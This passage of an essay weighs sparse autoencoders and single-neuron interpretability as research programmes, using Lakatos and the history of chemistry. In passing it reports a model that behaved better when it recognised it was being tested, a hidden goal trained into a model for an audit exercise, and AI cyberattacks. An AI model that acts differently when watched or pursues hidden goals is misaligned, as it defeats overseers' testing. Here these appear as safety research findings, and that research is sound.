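The standard for repairs is clear enough in the best cases. One of Lakatos's favourites, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's mechanics to calculate when and where a comet would return. No rival theory could have predicted this, and the comet came. But Lakatos required such successes only now and then. In Lakatos and Musgrave he wrote that this leaves "sufficient rational scope for dogmatic adherence to a programme". For Prout's supporters, "now and then" meant most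 of a century. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, nobody can use the standard to decide when to stop waiting.

The takeover question comes from Lakatos's observation that scientists rarely drop a theory because of an anomaly alone. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit disagreed slightly with Newton's law, but they abandoned the law only after Einstein offered a better one. According to Allan's summary of Lakatos, a rival must also explain the earlier predictive successes of the programme it supersedes. Einstein's theory does this because it gives almost the same results as Newton's where gravity is weak.

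Even so, a careful astronomer who asked this question in 1600 would have rejected Copernicus. In Tycho's system, the Sun circled the Earth and the other planets circled the Sun. Although this system was wrong, it reproduced nearly everything Copernicus had explained about planetary motion, and it required no parallax.

A new theory also usually explains most, but not all, of what the old one explained. Chang, in *Who Cares about the History*, recalls Thomas Kuhn's point that a scientific revolution can lose knowledge the old system had established. Someone therefore has to judge whether what remains unexplained is important. When chemists abandoned phlogiston, they lost an explanation of the likeness among metals, which they could describe but had no way to measure. In Prout's case, the unexplained part was the main evidence for his hypothesis.

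Whether a hard core has returned depends on how strictly one reads it. Prout was wrong that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but nearly right that all elements share one building material. Most people who call Prout vindicated mean the second claim. Phlogiston is harder to defend, because its defenders would have to give up the claims that charcoal is especially rich in phlogiston and that plants take it from sunlight, leaving only the claim that metals lose something when they burn.

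### Dormant, mistaken or absorbed

The answers to these questions support one of three verdicts. A dormant programme has a hard core that is largely right, but something outside the core is blocking its progress. The typical evidence is a regularity that no rival explains, together with independent reasons to blame a particular obstacle for the lack of progress. A mistaken programme has a wrong hard core, and a rival can account for nearly everything it achieved. An absorbed programme also has a wrong hard core, but other work still uses some of its methods or results.

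The theory of heat is the clearest case of absorption. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits the book with founding thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Carnot wanted to know how much work any engine could get out of heat. He treated heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that Lavoisier had listed as an element, and assumed that nothing could create or destroy it. On this view, a steam engine gets work by letting caloric fall from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, much as a mill gets work from falling water.

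Carnot's theorem states that no engine working between two given temperatures can get more work from the same heat than a reversible engine, which can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. If a reversible engine got 30 units of work from 100 units of heat, and an inventor's engine got 40, then 30 of those 40 units could run the reversible engine backwards and return all 100 units of heat to the boiler. Everything would then be as it was at the start, except that 10 units of work would have appeared from nowhere. Carnot took this to be impossible, so the inventor's engine cannot exist.

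In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that heat and work can be converted into each other. An engine therefore uses up some of its heat, caloric does not exist, and the proof above fails. With the same figures, the inventor's engine passes only 60 units of heat to the condenser, while the reversed engine draws 70 out of it. The pair produces 10 units of work from the 10 units of heat it takes from the condenser, so no work is created from nothing and there is no contradiction.

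Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson in 1851 saved the theorem by giving its proof a new premise. In Thomson's version, no engine can produce work merely by cooling something that is already the coldest thing around. The inventor's pair of engines would do that. The new premise became the second law of thermodynamics, and engineers still use Carnot's limit. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, that is one third.

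Norton adds that the idea of a reversible process contradicts itself, since the process must be in perfect balance at every moment and also move. Physicists also kept this idea, and treat it as a limit that real engines can approach. Carnot's reasoning proved more useful than his belief in the fluid or the exact sense of his terms.

*Productive mistakes, not perfect answers*, an essay from the AI alignment company Conjecture, says that researchers usually correct and adapt an idea, and often end up discarding all but a small part of it. That is plausible, but almost any idea leaves something behind, so it becomes too easy to call an idea "absorbed". The label should require a particular theorem, method or measurement that later researchers adopted and still use. Phlogiston chemists discovered several gases, including oxygen, but these were findings that every theory of burning then had to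 explain, not parts of phlogiston theory that other chemists adopted. "Mistaken" therefore remains the better description of the theory.

### How much a sign is worth

These questions were drawn from the history of Prout and phlogiston, so they naturally fit those two cases. Accounts of that history are also tidier than the events were. Lakatos conceded in a footnote that part of his account of Prout was "rational reconstruction rather than actual history", because Prout himself had denied that there were any anomalies.

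A worse problem is how the cases are selected. People write about Prout and Wegener because their ideas recovered, and far fewer people read about ideas that showed the same signs but never did. For example, some twentieth-century geologists held that the Earth had expanded, and pointed out that the continents fit together well on a smaller globe. They relied on much the same regularity as Wegener, but their theory was mistaken. Without a count of such cases, nobody can tell how often a sign appears in ideas that never recover.

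Suppose that scientists have shelved 1,000 ideas and that 50 of them, or 5%, will recover. A certain sign appears in 80% of the ideas that will recover and in 30% of the rest, so 40 ideas that will recover show it, along with 285 that won't. Of these 325 ideas, about 12% will recover. An idea that shows the sign is therefore more than twice as likely to recover as the average shelved idea, but it still probably won't.

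The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all shelved ideas that recover. If 1% recover, the same sign raises an idea's chance of recovery to less than 3%. If 20% recover, it raises the chance to 40%.

Three independent signs of this strength would raise the chance from the original 5% to about one half. But the five questions are not independent. The two that best separate Prout from phlogiston overlap a great deal, because if a regularity is still unexplained, no rival has taken over all of the idea's successes.

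### Sleeping beauties

Citation studies come closest to counting late recoveries. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, began using the term "delayed recognition" in 1980. Papers that other researchers hardly cite for years and then cite often are now called "sleeping beauties", a name Anthony van Raan gave them in 2004.

Papers that gain recognition late are rare by most counts. *Better late than never?* (Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, 2003) tracked about 450,000 papers from their publication in 1980 until 2000. A quarter of them received more than 15 citations, but only 0.3% of those uncited in their first five years did. Sixty papers had at most one citation in their first three years and later received at least 50, and at least ten times the average for their journal. *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) gives this as 1.3 papers in every 10,000.

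The number depends on the definition. When Glänzel and colleagues asked for at most two citations over five years instead, the 60 papers fell to 16. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, tried to avoid such thresholds. Their "beauty coefficient" draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and measures how far the paper fell below that line on the way:

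B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 10 in year ten scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year from 0 to 10 follows the line exactly and scores 0. Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found a smooth spread of scores, with no natural gap between sleeping beauties and other papers, so any estimate of how common sleeping beauties are depends on the chosen cutoff.

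Garfield's 1980 article shows how much this choice can matter. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other researchers cited it only 10 times in 25 years, before interest picked up in 2007. The article counts as a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria but not by Garfield's, which include self-citations, because Garfield had cited it 16 times in its first decade or so.

A better definition would still not supply the missing base rate. These studies count papers that few people noticed, whereas this report concerns ideas that many people noticed, tested and gave up. Chemists argued about Prout's hypothesis for a century. By contrast, one of the highest scores that Ke and colleagues found belongs to a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which nobody had refuted. Demand for the recipe rose sharply in the 2000s, after physicists had isolated graphene, the single layer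 of carbon atoms that it can help to produce. For about 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Many of these papers seem to have lacked users at first and to have had no anomaly to overcome.

Citations also measure attention rather than truth. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, noted that if citations arrive partly at random, some neglected papers will gain citations later by chance. The 1.3 in 10,000 is also a share of all papers, including those that succeeded immediately. A base rate for recovery would have to be the share of failed papers that later recovered.

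*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a follow-up to van Raan's first study, cites his earlier finding that a deeply sleeping paper's chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Something similar may be true of abandoned programmes, but no one has shown it.

### An idea can be true and useless

Prout's hypothesis was a claim about nature, so it only had to be true. Most alignment agendas aim to produce a method, which has to work on the AI systems developers build, require no more resources than they will commit, and do something that simpler methods cannot.

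An idea can fail to produce a practical method even if every assumption behind it is correct. Carnot's reversible engine is the most efficient engine that physics allows, but heat has to flow into it with no temperature difference to drive the flow, so a single stroke would take forever and the engine would deliver no power. Methods can also succeed without a correct theory. Smiths smelted iron with charcoal for some three thousand years before anyone could explain why it worked.

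An engineering agenda's assumptions need to be judged separately from its method. For example, the superposition hypothesis may well be true even if sparse autoencoders are a poor way to find a network's concepts. In that case, the assumption could be dormant or already accepted, while the method could have no future.

The takeover question is also a harder test for a method than for a theory, because a rival tool only has to do the same job, while a rival theory has to explain what the old one explained. The simpler tool that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests doesn't explain how a network stores its concepts, but users who only want to detect harmful requests don't need it to.

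Cost can count as an outside obstacle, because computing tends to get cheaper and a method that is too expensive today may be affordable in a few years. But cheaper computing usually helps the rival method too, so supporters who blame cost need to show that the gap between the two is closing.

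## Do sparse autoencoders fail as a tool, or is the theory behind them wrong?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on a theory about how neural networks represent concepts. Each layer of a language model turns every word, or piece of a word, in a text into a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. The first part of the theory is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the list moves in that direction. The second part, superposition, is that these directions overlap but rarely cause confusion, because only a few concepts are present at once. These two parts form the agenda's hard core, while the claim that an SAE can recover the directions belongs to the protective belt.

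### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes one of the model's lists, x, and converts it into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each direction in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. Each row of W_dec is one direction, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature is present. The function σ replaces small and negative entries with zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

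L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of nonzero entries in z, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct x from few features.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and represents three concepts as directions spaced evenly around a circle: cats at (1, 0), trains at (−0.5, 0.87) and Paris at (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE has learned exactly these directions and uses them both to read x and to rebuild it, with no offsets and λ = 0.1. A text about cats produces x = (2, 0). The dot products of x with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The SAE sets the negative values to zero, so z is (2, 0, 0), which rebuilds x perfectly from one feature with a loss of 0.1.

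For a text about a cat on a train, the network adds two units of cats to one of trains and gets x = (1.5, 0.87). The products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the SAE detects a cat but no train. It rebuilds x as (1.5, 0), with a squared error of about 0.75 and a loss of 0.85. The right answer, z = (2, 1, 0), would have a loss of 0.2, but this SAE cannot produce it. The SAE therefore misses a concept even though the theory holds exactly in this network and the dictionary is perfect.

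The penalty can also favour the wrong dictionary. Every text about poodles is also about dogs. If the SAE has separate features for dogs and poodles, the penalty on a text about poodles is 2λ. If the poodle feature also includes the dog direction, the penalty falls to λ, and the SAE can rebuild the text equally well. Training therefore favours a dog feature that does not respond to poodles. Researchers call this problem feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the flaws that keep SAEs from capturing a network's true concepts, if such concepts exist.

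### The early successes

Anthropic's researchers made superposition plausible in 2022 with toy models, which were small enough for them to watch it arise. The next year they trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, most of which people could recognise. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes one for God. In May 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. When the researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in nearly everything it wrote.

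These demonstrations did not compare SAEs with other ways of doing the same job. Before the 2024 paper came out, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, had published probabilities for what it would achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024) he scored it by adding 1 − p for each thing it did and subtracting p for each thing it did not, where p was the probability he had given. A paper that met his expectations would score about zero, and this one scored −0.74. He complained that Anthropic had not yet shown SAEs to be competitive for diagnosing and debugging models.

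### Against simpler tools

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with a simpler tool, the linear probe, at detecting harmful requests, using Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model. A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples and scores a prompt by how far the model's activity lies along it. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team expected SAEs to do better on this second set, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn patterns that occur in the training data only by chance.

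The linear probe instead did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used a single SAE feature failed to fit even the training examples. Those that used about 20 features did fit them, but were distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of on x. This lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information that the model had.

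This result counts against the tool but, if anything, supports part of the theory. A linear probe is a direction, and one direction was enough to detect harmful intent almost perfectly. The implications for superposition are less clear. Smith and colleagues thought the probe's direction might blend a great many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to match it.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results across many different datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose difficult conditions in which they expected SAEs to help. SAEs occasionally did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary detectors did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that some future form of SAE may prove useful even though current ones are not.

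*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts and to steering, which is altering a model's internal activity so that a concept appears in its output. It used two Gemma models and gave the rival methods 144 labelled examples of each concept, half of which contained it. The simplest rival takes the average activity on the examples with the concept and subtracts the average on those without it. Another rival, LoRA, retrains a model using little computation. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

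| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAEs' poor showing on the automated system that had written the existing labels. The detection results support this explanation. Choosing each feature by how well it picked out the labelled examples raised the SAE score by 0.222, which closed nine tenths of the gap to the best method. Even then, the SAE barely beat a program that counts words, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

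Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that better labels help with steering. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and searched for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on the rest. They kept the 50 best matches, set each feature to a high value and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums the SAEs did about as well as LoRA had for Wu and colleagues, but prompting still did better.

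This comparison is too weak to support the claim in the paper's title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards topics they had chosen because an SAE had a matching feature, whereas LoRA's score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the old concepts, so the new topics were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

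Their more interesting finding is that features that merely matched a tag tended to steer the model towards that topic. They had included a filter for features that were likely to influence the model's output, but removing it made little difference. At least some of the directions that SAEs find therefore affect behaviour as the theory predicts. This is not evidence that the dictionary is complete, because the steering procedure adds back x − x̂, everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

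### Do the features belong to the network?

If SAEs recover the features a network has learned to use, they should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with randomly set weights. Automated interpretability ratings were about the same for features from random and trained networks. Some of the apparent structure probably comes from the text itself, or from how easily a rater can find a theme in a handful of examples. A trained network's features may still be meaningful, but a person's ability to interpret a feature is no longer good evidence that the network uses it.

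Two SAEs trained on the same network should also find the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, separate runs had only about 30% of their features in common. Such low agreement would normally be a reason to doubt the method before doubting that the features exist. But a network may have no unique set of features to find, in which case the theory would be partly at fault.

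Korznikov and colleagues reported a 9% recovery rate on artificial data. The theory could not be at fault there, so the method was clearly to blame. On real models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts kept random values throughout training, and the two scored almost the same on the usual measures of quality.

### Looking for the unexpected

All the comparisons with simpler tools began with a concept that somebody had already named. The best defence of SAEs is that they can help an auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model and so has no such concept to start from. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, credits SAEs with several discoveries that nobody had specified in advance, such as that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes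 plan ahead. In a blind exercise, SAEs also helped researchers find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model.

Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected the data and said it might never have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. The correction presumably also improved the linear probe, which outperformed the SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws without SAEs, by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

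SAEs have had less success in audits when the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from an SAE.

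Anthropic's researchers have continued to develop SAEs. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. This could help with a problem exposed by AxBench, where the features that were best at detecting a concept were no better at steering towards it. The June edition introduced an SAE that works with averages over a whole conversational turn, whereas earlier versions took one word or piece of a word at a time. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

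### Why two laboratories changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues defend Google DeepMind's change of course. They recommend that researchers try the simplest method first and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objectively scored tasks on today's models that stand in for the eventual goal.

By this standard, they judged their own SAE work harshly. For much of 2024 they had tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a smaller error would make possible. They also observed that the error "shows no signs of going away". They had learned far more from proxy tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

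The argument depends on timing as well as evidence. Nanda and colleagues want their research to pay off within about ten years, and particularly value work that would help if human-level AI arrives in two to five. They do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to popularise SAEs, announced a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim to understand a network fully by decomposing it into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that a full explanation has been hard to achieve, but also gives reasons unrelated to whether the theory is true. Newer models can solve more problems without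 writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers.

These decisions were largely about limited time, as was MIRI's decision on agent foundations. A chemist in 1865 who had to finish an analysis within days would have been right to use Stas's atomic weights and ignore Prout's hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis was true.

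### Closer to Prout or to phlogiston?

The unexplained regularity is weaker here than it was for Prout. Single directions can be used to detect and steer many concepts, which any theory of neural networks has to explain. But this supports only the first half of the hard core, and linear probes depend on that half as much as SAEs do. The best-known evidence for superposition was that single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now attributes this pattern mostly to other causes. Nobody has calculated odds for superposition like those Strutt gave for whole-number atomic weights.

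Supporters of SAEs have a better case than supporters of Prout's hypothesis had in 1901 for blaming poor results on something outside the theory. They can blame the training method, and the artificial data provide evidence that this method is faulty, regardless of whether real networks use superposition. But this evidence doesn't show that the theory is right, because a faulty tool would perform badly whether or not there was anything for it to find.

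Repairs to the method have had mixed results. Most new versions improved reconstruction but not performance on practical tasks, and the predicted advantage on unfamiliar data did not appear. Smith and colleagues saw more promise in Matryoshka SAEs, a modest change to the loss that substantially reduces feature absorption. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small success of the kind Lakatos asked for when a procedure they had tuned on one layer of the model also worked on a layer they had set aside.

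Other methods now do much of the work SAEs were used for. Linear probes are better at detecting a known concept, and prompting is better at steering. Even in open-ended discovery, SAEs now compete with tools that translate a network's activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which was used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another competitor, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts behind a model's reasoning.

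Nobody has yet claimed that SAEs have returned after a long absence, so there is no reason to ask whether their hard core has returned.

SAEs in their present form will most likely be absorbed as one exploratory tool among several. The idea that concepts are directions doesn't need rescuing, since most of the competing methods assume it. Superposition might be dormant, in which case the closest parallel is Prout's hypothesis. Nineteenth-century chemists couldn't separate isotopes, and SAEs may likewise be unable to separate a network's features. But the chemists had atomic weights that any new instrument's results would have to fit, whereas interpretability researchers have no independent list of a real network's concepts to check a new dictionary against.

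The case for dormancy would be much stronger if a new dictionary method found the same features in separate runs, recovered most of the features in artificial data, and beat probes and prompting on tasks that its designers did not use to develop it. Consistency between runs alone would not be enough, because a method can make the same mistake every time, as Marignac suspected of Stas's analyses.

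Evidence that the hard core is wrong would have to come from interventions. If a network computes with sparse features, researchers should be able to predict how changing a few of them will change its behaviour, without adding back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the predictions stayed poor across many kinds of dictionary until researchers used so many features at a time that the description was no longer sparse, it would be hard to blame one training method. The result would be most convincing if the same methods worked on artificial networks with known features, since that would show they can find such features where they exist.

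## Were single neurons given up too early?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they had concluded that they could not interpret a network's own neurons. In 2026 three groups published evidence that this conclusion was at least partly wrong.

### How researchers gave neurons up

A neuron in an artificial network combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and researchers say it fires when that number is large. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect the images or texts that make it fire most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, this way. They treated directions, meaning combinations of neurons, as the basic units of a network, but often found it most helpful to talk about single neurons.

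One neuron, labelled 4e:55, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The team also traced a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons, and introduced the idea of superposition to explain it.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, by then at OpenAI, started a project to automate the search. One language model read the texts that made a neuron fire and wrote a short description. A model then used the description to guess how strongly the neuron would fire on each word, and the project scored the guesses against the real activations. The network under study, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons. Cammarata recalls that, by the most generous measure, the project found about 1.7% of them interpretable. In the same year, a rater in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model scored neurons on a scale up to 14. The median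 neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give two further reasons why the field moved away from neurons. Networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and single facts seemed to involve many neurons.

### Circuits made of single neurons

The most careful comparison of neurons with SAE features comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of internal units that together produce a behaviour, in this case making a verb agree with its subject ("The parents" leads to "are", "The parent" to "is"). For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributed to the right choice. They kept the units with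 the largest effects, fixed all the others at their average activation and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

Faithfulness and completeness are two scores for a circuit. Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is", and this gap falls to 0 when every unit is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives a gap of 0.2 points, the circuit's completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since nothing outside it should matter.

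In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, about as many units as the SAE circuits needed. The model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so the circuit used fewer than one neuron in 2,000. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured neurons in the wrong place. Each layer of this model computes 14,336 activations and then mixes them into 4,096 numbers, which it passes on. Researchers had used the mixed numbers as their baseline, and circuits built from those were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Neurons are also the model's own parts, so unlike any dictionary, they leave no reconstruction error.

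Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

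These experiments remove much of the reason for preferring SAE features in this kind of work, but even a small circuit can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A V shape

Cammarata went further in an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He had seen the images for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might all show. He decided it was a V, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it.

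He revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This claim is weaker because it allows the neuron to have two related functions, whereas a pure V detector would not respond to a cat without a V in its face.

Cammarata's general explanation for such neurons is recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

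Superposition would instead combine unrelated features in one neuron. Many other groupings would have worked equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's features would tell a researcher almost nothing about the others.

The two explanations also make different predictions about smaller networks. Each neuron should represent more unrelated concepts if superposition is right, but a broader concept if recursive generalization is right. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the pattern recursive generalization predicts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car in a small network and separate neurons for specific cars in a large one. He also added later architectural improvements to the network without changing its size or training data, and the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

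He also rejects the old car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored the car signal among dog neurons, later neurons should have recovered it, and he found none that did. These results are better evidence than the V because they come from changing the network or tracing its connections. People still had to judge which neurons were "interpretable", though.

For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, called poles, separately because each can signal something different. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and the audit left 2–4% unexplained.

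Even if these figures are right, superposition may still exist elsewhere in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons of a layer all write into the same list of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap. Many SAEs read this shared list rather than the neurons, so finding readable neurons would not by itself prove that the problem SAEs were built to solve doesn't exist.

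### What counts as one job?

News reports often compare the 1.7% from 2023 with the 90% from 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activity a written description could predict well, while the 90% is the share of poles with one main job, in a newer and much larger model.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, an easier standard or both, and the figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

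IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the example neurons still seem to have more than one. The worry is reasonable, because almost any two things have something in common. If a neuron fired for cats and pianos, an observer could say that it detects things found in living rooms.

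Cammarata admits that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he counts and on whether he treats, for example, similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Allowing "related offshoots" makes it easier to find a single job for a neuron, much as allowing halves and then quarters of a hydrogen atom made Prout's hypothesis easier to satisfy.

Some labels have passed a real check, though. Cammarata found a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses written in an unreadable code. He thought he had at last found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of things. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. The label could easily have failed this check, because nobody had used the decoded addresses to choose it.

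InceptionV1 itself also provides some evidence against relying on neurons alone. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs trained on the network's early layers revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed by examining single neurons. The SAEs also split some neurons that responded to several different things into simpler parts. A network with mostly readable neurons can therefore still spread some of its features across several neurons.

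Other critics doubt how much readable neurons would achieve. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch. *Media Monitor* also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might help to carry out a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and nobody could tell this from the two descriptions. This objection also applies to SAE features. It limits what an auditor could promise, but it doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units to study.

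### Chlorine again?

The cat-and-car neuron resembles chlorine in the history of Prout's hypothesis. Both observations were correct, but looked like refutations because of a hidden assumption. Chemists assumed that their methods separated pure elements, and interpretability researchers assumed that a neuron's concept would be a familiar kind of object. The circuit comparison by Arora and colleagues also fits this pattern, since part of the case against neurons came from measuring the wrong numbers.

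The resemblance is weaker in how the anomaly went away. Aston's mass spectrograph put chlorine's lines at 35 and 37 regardless of what he hoped to see, while Cammarata looked again at images he already had and thought of a better word for them. The hard core has also become looser. Few people now defend one concept per neuron, and the current claim is that a neuron has a few jobs that can be described briefly. On that reading, neuron-level interpretability looks like a dormant programme that researchers left too early, provided the descriptions predict something.

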